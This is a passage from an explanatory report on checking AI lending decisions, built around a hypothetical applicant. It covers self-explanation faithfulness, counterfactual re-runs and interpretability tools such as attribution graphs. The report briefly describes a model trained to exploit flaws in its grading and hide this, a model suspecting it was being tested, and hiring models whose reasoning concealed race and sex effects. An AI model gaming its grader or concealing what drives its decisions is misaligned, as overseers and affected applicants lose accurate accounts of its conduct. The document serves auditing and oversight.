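| After training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the researchers had not taught, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same preferences, after that training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. Versions that had not learned the preferences gave reports that barely correlated with them. The researchers trained the models to report accurately using the true weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The last two rows are the most encouraging for a lender because they concern preferences the models already had.

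A correlation of 0.75 is still too low for an adverse action notice. The reported weights account for about 56% (0.75²) of the variation in the actual ones, so a model could easily list the wrong factor first. The experiment also measured general weights for a type of choice, using five attributes that the researchers had listed. From these, Ana could learn which factors usually affect the model's decisions but not why it refused her, and her letter has no fixed list of attributes.

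In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to explaining individual answers. In one experiment, they added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to report whether and how its answer would change without the hint. Before training, the model rarely reported that the hint had made a difference, and 8.9% of its reports were completely correct. After training, 83.4% were. A different model given the same training to explain Qwen3-8B reached only 58.1%, which again suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining itself.

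A lender could in principle train a model in this way on thousands of altered loan files. But the training teaches the model to predict what would happen if part of the input were removed, and the lender can find that out by removing that part of Ana's file and running the decision model again. The trained explanation would be quicker and cheaper, but sometimes wrong. It would also come from a retrained copy rather than the model that makes the decisions, which Li and colleagues left unchanged. They write that such reports "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios", which surely include a decision on a 15,000-dollar loan.

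### The comparison with loan officers

A lender could reply that this holds a model to a standard that no person meets. The lender could argue that loan officers also misjudge their own reasons and the law accepts their explanations, so it should accept a model's if they are about as reliable.

The claim about people has some support. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't accurately report what influenced them, though later results are mixed. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80, close to the 0.75 that their trained models reached. But 0.80 is the best human result, it comes from experiments on choices in general rather than loan refusals, and lenders would mostly be using models without this training. The comparison supports the view that a model could become as reliable as a person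 at a simple task, but it doesn't show that the model that refused Ana is that reliable.

The claim about the law is only half true, because Regulation B's duty of accuracy also applies to loan officers. An officer who refuses Ana because of the birth and writes "length of employment" has broken the rule. Lenders often go unpunished for giving false reasons like this because nobody can prove what the officer was thinking. That makes the rule harder to enforce, but it doesn't lower the standard for officers or for models.

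Even if models and loan officers were equally reliable, they would differ in ways that affect how far a lender should trust their explanations.

The lender is responsible for the notice whether an officer or a model makes the decision, which narrows the difference in accountability. However, a court can compare an officer's answers with emails and colleagues' accounts, and consider whether the officer has a motive to lie. The lender can also discipline the officer. Asking the model again only produces more text whose reliability is equally uncertain.

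Scale makes a model's errors more serious. If one of fifty loan officers penalizes mothers for career breaks and records a different reason, the other 49 may not. A lender that uses one model for every application repeats the same hidden error throughout, but it can also find the error by testing one model instead of fifty people.

The ability to re-run the decision weakens the lender's argument most. A lender that has kept the same version of its model can run it again on Ana's file without the sentence about her son. An officer cannot forget the file and read it afresh, which is partly why the law has had to rely on officers' own accounts. The lender therefore has much less excuse for relying on an untested account, and the test could even produce better evidence than an officer could ever provide.

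The comparison therefore works against anyone who would ban self-explanations because they come without numbers. It does not excuse a lender from checking them.

### What a lender would have to show

Neither Regulation B nor its commentary explains how to validate a self-explanation, so the test has to follow from the duty of accuracy. Before using a model's stated reason as a principal reason, a lender would need evidence on these points:

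- **The right text.** The tests must use the same version of the model, the same prompt and similar documents, and must examine the text from which the notice takes its reasons. A good result for the chain of thought says little about a reason requested afterwards. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task.
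- **Effect.** Changing a stated factor should change the probability of refusal, and by more than changing the factors that the explanation leaves out. If Ana's balances and her short time in the job would each be enough for a refusal, the lender would have to change both together, because, as *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out, every single factor looks unnecessary in such a case.
- **Omissions.** The lender must also alter facts that the explanation doesn't mention, especially any connected with a prohibited basis, and find that none had a comparable effect.
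- **Consistency.** The model should give the same principal reasons each time the lender asks, so that the lender can't pick among its answers.
- **The error rate.** An average score is not enough, because each applicant is entitled to an accurate notice. If a lender checks 300 randomly chosen refusals and finds no wrong reasons, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

Regulation B does not specify an acceptable error rate or which test of faithfulness to use when tests disagree. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that whoever evaluates an explanation report which test they used and why they chose it. An examiner could then dispute the choice.

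Suppose Ana's model writes "unstable employment" in its chain of thought. The lender could run her file again with a letter that attributes the seven-month gap to a training course instead of the birth. If the model now usually approves her, the birth mattered and the stated reason was at best incomplete. If it still declines her, and approves her only when the gap is removed, the lender has good grounds for giving "gap in employment" as the reason. In either case, the lender's evidence for the reason comes from the experiment, and the model's account only helps it choose what to test.

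## Changing the application and running the model again

A lender that must re-run the model to check the stated reasons could instead base the explanation on the re-runs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining automated decisions this way in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000.

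### Finding the smallest change

Many changes could reverse a refusal, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Let x be the applicant's record, f the model, y′ the output the applicant wants and x′ an altered record. The counterfactual is the solution to:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an altered record whose output misses the target, and d measures how far that record is from the real one. The lender finds the record with the lowest total, then raises λ and repeats the search until the output is close enough to y′. The researchers suggest this distance:

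d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the median on factor k. Dividing by it puts months and percentages on a common scale. This distance also tends to produce answers that change only a few factors.

On her first scorecard, Ana needs ten more points. Suppose she could get them by cutting her card use from 82% to 49% of her limits, or by having been in her job for 36 months instead of five. If the median absolute deviations are 22 percentage points and 40 months, the distances are 33/22 = 1.5 and 31/40 ≈ 0.8. The job change ranks first because its distance is smaller, even though Ana might pay off her cards long before she has worked another 31 months. Górski therefore separates counterfactual explanations from "actionable recourse", which tells people about changes they may be able to make, such as cancelling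 a credit card, rather than impossible ones, such as becoming younger.

A counterfactual refers only to a model's inputs and outputs. Wachter and colleagues used their models' internals to speed up the search, but a lender can instead try altered records one by one, so it can use the method on a language model it rents. An outside auditor could do the same if the lender let the auditor submit test cases.

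### Testing the employment gap

The formula assumes that each record has one output. A language model may answer differently each time, so the lender has to compare refusal rates:

1. Choose a factor.
2. Edit the file so that only this factor changes.
3. Run both versions many times, with the same model version, prompt and settings.
4. Compare how often the model refuses.

To test the gap, the lender changes "I had no job for seven months after my son was born" to "I stayed in work after my son was born". The birth and the five months in her current job stay in the file. Suppose the model refuses in 140 of 200 runs with the gap (70%) and in 90 of 200 without it (45%). The difference is 25 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is:

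1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) ≈ 0.09

The real difference is therefore probably between 16 and 34 points, which is good evidence that the gap counted against Ana.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used the same procedure to investigate unexpected behaviour in language models. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated which numbers a short piece of code could return. When the researchers renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. Thirty runs are plenty for an effect that large, but they would leave a margin of error of 24 points on Ana's 25-point difference. A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost one or two dollars. Ana's file is longer and needs more runs, but the cost would probably still be small compared with a loan of 15,000 dollars.

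The 200 runs also show that Ana's refusal was partly bad luck if the lender ran the model only once, because the model approves the same file 30% of the time. The lender can't tell her that she would have got the loan without the gap, because removing it eliminates only about 25 of every 70 refusals, or 36%. It can accurately say that the gap raised her chance of refusal from 45% to 70%, but that would be an unusual statement in an adverse action notice.

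The lender could avoid this by running every application 200 times and refusing those that the model declines in more than half the runs. Ana would then be refused with the gap and approved without it. But the 45% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so another 200 runs might reverse the result.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Suppose the tester deletes the sentence about the gap, and the refusal rate falls to 30%. The tester would attribute 40 points to the gap, although 15 of them come from removing the mention of the birth.

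Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had language models write the edits, with instructions on what to change and what to leave alone. One of their examples is the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To measure the effect of service on a predicted star rating, the edit should make the waiter friendly and keep the praise for the decor. They estimate the effect by averaging over K edited versions x̃ᵢ:

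effect ≈ (1/K) × Σᵢ [f(x̃ᵢ) − f(x)]

The researchers compared these estimates with ones based on edits written by people. When ChatGPT wrote the edits after seeing a few examples, the average error was 0.30 with one edit and 0.28 with ten. When the researchers instead used an existing review with the desired service rating, the error was 0.52 with their best matching method and 0.66 with a random choice. A lender could likewise compare Ana with a real applicant who had no gap, but it would struggle to find one whose file is otherwise the same.

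The tester must also decide whether to change the consequences of the gap. If Ana had worked during those seven months, she might have lower card balances today. For an adverse action notice, the tester should leave the balances as they are, because the notice concerns how the model treated the gap. Changing them too would instead test how Ana would have fared if she had never been out of work.

### Unrealistic files and accidental wording

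An altered record can be close to the real one and still be impossible. When Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicted law students' grades, one counterfactual produced with a cruder distance measure required a previous grade average of −1.6. Similarly, when Mayne and colleagues applied the text-editing method from *Walk the Talk?* to breast cancer records, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent.

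In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) conclude that tests based on altering inputs are unreliable for language models. Their reasons are that removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that text written by one model may contain patterns that affect another model's response.

That seems too pessimistic, because a lender can measure how much the wording matters. It could have the editing model rewrite Ana's letter several times without changing any facts. If the refusal rate stays near 70%, the wording is probably not responsible for the 25-point difference. If the rate moves between 50% and 80%, the lender has learned very little about what caused the difference. The 9-point margin covers only the variation between runs of the same text, not the variation between wordings.

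### Factors that matter together

If either of two factors is enough for a refusal, changing one at a time won't show that either matters, because the other still produces the refusal. The drop-one method has the same problem. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing only single changes.

Testing pairs takes many runs. With ten factors, there are 10 single changes and 45 pairs, so the lender needs 56 versions of the file, including the original. At 200 runs each, that is 11,200 runs for one applicant. Even if none of the 55 changes had any effect, two or three would probably exceed the 95% margin by chance, so the lender should repeat any promising test with fresh runs.

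### Asking the model for the counterfactual

Asking the model what would have changed its decision would take much less computation. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset had only two to four factors, so they could run every combination and find the smallest change that reversed each prediction.

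When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that reversed the prediction but changed far more than necessary. When asked what would raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 responded in 46% of cases with the largest possible house, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, and on the income data the share of counterfactuals that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

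In Ana's case, the unprompted answer might be "no debts and ten years in the job", which is true but useless. The minimal answer might be "reduce your card use to 78%". This is worse, because she could follow the advice and be refused again.

The researchers ruled out some simple causes of the failures. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were stable except near the boundary, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The reasoning models could also compare distances almost perfectly. But in 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the altered case and wrote about the decision as if some other system had made it.

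Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would reverse. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between ability and success, but their task required exact thresholds, whereas replacing a few emotional words may be enough to reverse the classification of a film review. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to what people considered important, but they reversed the model's answer less often. A lender therefore can't tell from how sensible a counterfactual looks whether it would change the model's decision.

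Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript. In a separate test with two small models, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own after the same training. This conflicts with the evidence of self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported in 2026. Whether models have such self-knowledge remains an open question, but the answer matters little to a lender that runs the model again with the suggested changes.

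### Advice on getting a different result

Ana can't undo her employment gap, so a counterfactual about it doesn't show her anything she can change. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, partly for this reason. The lender could test card use of 70%, 60% and 50%, and 12 or 18 months in her current job, and report the changes that bring the refusal rate below its cut-off. It could still report only the counterfactuals that embarrass it least, as it could with competing attribution methods.

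Advice that works in the test may fail in practice because changing one fact about an applicant can change others. If Ana raises her income by taking a better-paid job, her time in the job goes back to zero. The lender should test both changes together before recommending that she switch jobs.

The advice also stops being reliable when the lender or its supplier updates the model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep the old model for the applicant's next decision, or promise by contract to approve the loan if the applicant meets the stated conditions within a set time. A lender that rents its model may be unable to keep the old version, but it could still make the promise, presumably with exceptions for applicants who take on new debts or miss payments. Without either commitment, a lender that tells an applicant what they could do in future, as Minnesota requires, is only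 predicting the next decision.

### Principal reasons and the logic involved

The smallest change that reverses a decision need not involve a principal reason. Suppose Ana had lost only 5 points for her time in the job on the first scorecard, instead of 14. She would have scored 59, and a slightly higher income would have got her the loan. But she lost 4 points for income and 20 for card balances. A US notice that listed income because it was the easiest factor to change would omit the main reason.

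A lender can identify principal reasons from repeated runs if it tests every plausible factor and ranks the factors by their effect on the refusal rate. It must choose a comparison value for each factor, much as it chooses a baseline for feature attribution, but here it can state the comparison in words and check it directly.

The tests can also reveal a prohibited basis that the lender would never list. In the law school data, Wachter and colleagues found that the counterfactuals for Black students included being white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Ana's lender would therefore still have to test the birth separately.

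European law requires the controller to explain the procedure and principles it applied, though the Court of Justice accepted that it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. A single comparison shows that the gap mattered but not why. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may be insufficient where people need to understand how a system works or why it made its decision.

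The lender can get closer to a principle by running more comparisons, such as setting the gap at two, four, seven and twelve months in the files of many men and women. If refusals rise sharply after six months for everyone, "the model counts gaps of more than six months against applicants" is a fair description of how it decides, even though nobody wrote that rule. If refusals rise only for women who mention a birth, the lender has found a different principle, which is unlawful. But it would still not know whether the model treats a birth as a sign of lower income, another absence to come, or something the lender has not thought to test.

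## How mechanistic interpretability traces a decision inside a model

Re-running Ana's file leaves a step in the decision unexplained. Researchers use mechanistic interpretability to look for that step in the numbers the model computes between reading her file and writing "decline".

### Activations and internal features

While a transformer processes Ana's file, it keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call the list at a given layer an activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each list, so a file of 6,000 tokens produces about 360 million numbers (6,000 × 26 × 2,304). A lender that runs the model itself can record them all.

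The individual numbers inside a model are hard to interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a typical neuron, one of the model's basic computing units, responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for internal features, which are patterns across many numbers that each correspond to a recognisable concept.

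The model computes internal features from the inputs in Ana's file. "Likely to be absent from work" could be an internal feature even though those words appear nowhere in her documents, and it might become active only because the file shows both the birth and a payment to a nursery. Input attribution would not reveal that inference. However, Ana can check an input by reading her own letter, while she has no way to check an internal feature, whose name is a researcher's interpretation.

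### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a simple classifier that detects one concept in a model's activations. The lender could collect 1,000 letters, half of which mention a recent birth, record the model's activations for each, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The formula can then estimate whether the model's activations for Ana contain information about a birth.

Palikhe and colleagues relay the objection that a probe may learn to do the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. A model may also represent a fact without using it, so even an accurate probe for births would not show that the birth affected Ana's refusal.

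Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The lender runs the model on Ana's real letter and on an edited letter that doesn't mention the birth. It then runs the real letter again, but at one layer and one token it replaces the activation with the one from the edited letter. Suppose the probability of "decline" is 80% for the real letter, 50% for the edited one and 59% after the replacement. The share of the effect that this one replacement removes is:

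(0.80 − 0.59) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.70

The lender can repeat this at other layers and tokens to map where the birth affects the decision. The map doesn't show what those parts of the model represent, and its accuracy depends on how well the letter was edited.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the lender has to decide in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder suggests concepts by itself. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

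x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction dⱼ is a candidate internal feature, and zⱼ is how active it is. For any one token, nearly all the z values are zero. Training minimises the average of this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty. Without it, the network could spread every activation over thousands of directions that nobody could label. A feature with an activity of 2 adds 2λ to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 2λ. The network is therefore less likely to learn concepts that are faint or rare.

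In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, a few common and most rare. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth found 43%. "Career break after a birth" is presumably rare in general text, so an autoencoder could easily miss it.

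Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to a random starting point.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Features that are easy to interpret | 0.90 | 0.87 |
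| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. But the results don't prove that the trained features are meaningless, because one of the partly random versions could still turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

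A team at Google DeepMind had already become sceptical of sparse autoencoders after testing them on a practical task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the training data. Simple linear probes were nearly perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature was much worse and could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted those examples but did distinctly worse on the new disguises. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probes. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not call them useless.

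The autoencoders did help the team notice a flaw in its data, where harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Even that advantage may be small, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for flaws of this kind. A lender that already suspects the birth influenced the decision would do better with a probe.

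### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point but not how one internal feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, addressed this with transcoders. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. A transcoder takes the same activation as the MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output using a small number of active features. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder's training loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

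To study one prompt, the researchers run the model and note which features are active. They hold the attention patterns fixed and add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each link from a source s to a later feature t then has a definite strength:

A = aₛ × w

Here aₛ is the source's activity, and w is the weight of its connection to the later feature, t. A source with an activity of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to t, and the sum of all contributions determines whether t becomes active. The result is an attribution graph that runs from the input tokens through internal features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They can usually remove about nine in ten nodes while losing about a fifth of the explanation.

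The clearest published example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A shortcut also led directly from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the researchers tested its findings on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Neither state appears in the prompt, so this is good evidence of an intermediate step that input attribution could not have found.

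### Tracing Ana's refusal

The same steps could in principle be applied to Ana's loan. In this hypothetical example, the lender has the model's weights and a transcoder for it, and the model answers with one word and no reasoning.

1. The analyst runs Ana's file, records the activations and notes that the probability of "decline" is 80%.
2. The transcoder converts the activations into active internal features. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, which would make about 1.4 million for a file of 6,000 tokens. Pruning leaves perhaps 60 that contribute noticeably to "decline".
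3. The analyst labels these by reading other texts in which each feature is active. One responds to passages about parental leave, school holidays and sick children, so the analyst calls it "absence for childcare". Another responds to unpaid card bills.
4. The analyst suppresses "absence for childcare" and runs the model again. The probability of "decline" falls to 45%, and the model's more likely answer is now "approve".
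5. As a check, the analyst suppresses several unrelated features just as strongly. The probability stays near 80%, so the fall was probably not a side effect of disturbing the model.

The lender would then have some evidence that the model both reacted to the birth and connected it with future absences. That evidence depends heavily on whether the feature is labelled correctly. A feature labelled "absence for childcare" might really represent family life in general. Ameisen and colleagues studied a much easier case, the addition of two numbers, where they could check each feature's activity on all 10,000 possible sums. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from examples of text alone.

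If the figure had fallen only to 78%, the feature could still have played a part, because a second route, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, might lead to the same answer.

### How often attribution graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough estimate based on their own judgment of what counted as satisfying. They add that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

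The more formal measurements are also mixed. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for about half of a set of prompts that excluded easy cases. The strength of a connection in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. The effects of a change in the version with the transcoder matched those in the original model reasonably well one layer later, but diverged increasingly over further layers. An analyst can therefore have some confidence in a single link, but much less in a chain that runs through the whole model.

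The method holds attention fixed, so it cannot explain why the model drew on one passage and not another, which would matter a great deal for a loan file. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed little more than a feature for the text after "(b)" leading to the answer "B". It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Similarly, Ana's graph might trace "decline" to a feature for "weak application" at the end of her letter without showing which of her documents had activated it.

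The graphs also leave out features that were not active. Suppose the model usually approves applicants when a feature for "steady employment" is active, and the mention of a birth keeps it inactive. The inactive feature would then be the main reason the model refused Ana, but it wouldn't appear in her graph unless the analyst thought to add it. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts to find such cases, so the analyst would have to edit Ana's letter again.

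Error nodes can hide the explanation altogether. The researchers could not trace why the model refused a request for malicious software written in garbled spelling, because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. Bank statements may well cause a similar problem because they contain abbreviations and reference numbers.

According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), anyone can now generate these graphs for popular models with public weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work. A lender that rents a closed model still depends on its supplier to generate the graphs.

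### Several explanations for one decision

Two analysts could trace the same refusal and produce different graphs. In one, the seven months without a job activate "unstable income", which leads to "decline". In the other, the birth activates "absence for childcare", which leads to "decline". If both graphs reproduce the output equally well, their fit alone cannot show which is right.

The choice of tool can change the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced its answer with two types of transcoder. When each layer had its own transcoder, the graph contained a chain of seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen. With a cross-layer transcoder, the whole chain collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the researchers acknowledge that it is unfaithful to the extent that the model really works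 through the longer chain.

On another prompt, the two types scored almost equally on a measure of how much of the graph consists of features rather than errors (0.80 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 for the others). On a stricter measure, which rewards complete explanations, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 and the others 0.37. An analyst's choice of measure can therefore determine whether two explanations appear equally good.

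The results with partly random autoencoders support the same conclusion, since very different dictionaries scored similarly. Korznikov and colleagues also cite earlier findings that sparse autoencoders are highly sensitive to their random starting values. Smith and colleagues go further and doubt whether a model contains a single true set of concepts.

Some explanations are still better than others. The two graphs of Ana's refusal predict different results. If the analyst suppresses "absence for childcare" in the original model and the refusal disappears, the graph that omits this feature is at best incomplete. But both features may matter, or the two labels may describe overlapping patterns, and then the experiment will not settle which label to use. The Copenhagen graphs are harder to choose between because they show the same concept and differ only in the number of steps. This difference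 would probably matter little for a loan decision.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Interpreting the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs takes a trained researcher. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says these tools "don't speak for themselves". By 2026 Anthropic was also using a method, described in the same paper, that turns an activation directly into text.

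Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. They make two copies of the model they want to study. The first receives an activation h and writes a short description z. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

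L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the rebuilt activation. After training, the descriptions carried enough information to reproduce 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The formula does not reward a description for being true or even readable. The researchers kept the text readable mainly by first training both copies on summaries written by another model.

Validation therefore has to come from elsewhere, and the researchers used several methods:

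- They tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations should encode, such as a user's occupation. The results improved during training, though sometimes only slightly.
- They edited a description, rebuilt the activation and fed the change back into the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". When they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, the model's rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time.
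- They compared the descriptions with other evidence. In one test, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.
- They looked for a known hidden cause. An earlier team had trained a model to exploit flaws in its own grading system and conceal this. AI agents that could read the descriptions identified the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

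Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly referred to Russian well before it wrote any, which suggested that it had inferred the user's native language from slight cues. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. A lender's model might similarly infer from a few details in Ana's letter that she will stop working, and descriptions of its activations might reveal that inference.

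The descriptions also contain many false statements. When given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

Those checks cover only statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Statements about what the model inferred can't be checked this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the copy that writes the description could add its own inferences. If Ana's activation contained only "recent birth", the copy might write "may leave work again" because it had learned that association in training. The lender would then mistake the copy's stereotype for part of the decision.

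### Long files and long reasoning

Optimists can point to rapid progress. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger transcoders reproduced the model more accurately and gave features that were easier to interpret. Anthropic's case studies from March 2025 covered its lightweight model and mostly short prompts. About a year later, the company was using natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, including on responses several thousand tokens long. These tools produce plain text, which other AI models can search and summarise so that a person doesn't have to read it all.

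An analyst may not need to examine every token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme, changing the relevant features had an effect only at the line break before the second line. If loan decisions also depend on a few tokens, tracing a decision based on a long file might be manageable.

Sceptics can reply that models rely most on attention when reading long documents, that attribution graphs do not explain attention, and that the graphs get larger as the prompt gets longer. Describing activations in words also takes a lot of computation, since the tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning about Ana's 6,000-token file, describing all 11,000 tokens would take 5.5 million tokens.

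Sampling only a few tokens from a response can miss the important ones. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response, and their tool detected this suspicion less often than a reader of the response would have. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement did not mention the suspicion.

Extended reasoning also makes a decision harder to trace, because each attribution graph explains only one output token. If the model has just written that Ana's income is unstable, the graph for "decline" will probably lead back to that sentence, which then needs another graph to explain it. If the refusal depended on three such steps, and each had an independent one-in-four chance of yielding a satisfactory graph, the analyst would succeed at all three only about 1.6% of the time (0.25³).

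Finding a suspicion worth testing doesn't require a complete trace, so the optimists have the better case if that is the aim. If descriptions from near the end of the model's reasoning about Ana keep mentioning childcare, the lender can remove the birth from her letter and rerun the whole decision, however long the reasoning is. The sceptics are right that none of these tools has yet fully explained a long decision.

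## Which legal duties evidence from inside the model could meet

Several teams have looked inside language models that were making decisions much like those on Ana's loan and job applications. Nearly all of this work concerns discrimination, since a researcher can easily change the name on an application and leave the rest alone. Much less work covers the ordinary reasons that most refusal notices give, such as high card balances.

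### Hidden race and sex effects in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied only the signals of race and sex, and told the models in four different ways not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the four open-weight models they tested showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men.

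The models' written reasoning did not reveal this. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the researchers changed the candidate's race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

The researchers then edited the open-weight models' activations. At each layer they averaged the activations for men's and women's applications and used the difference to define a direction for sex, u. They did the same for race. The edit moves each activation v to the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction, b:

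v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If women's files average 6 along the direction and men's average 2, b is 4. Every file, including one at 7, moves to 4, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell women from men. The edit kept the gaps below 2.5 points throughout, and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

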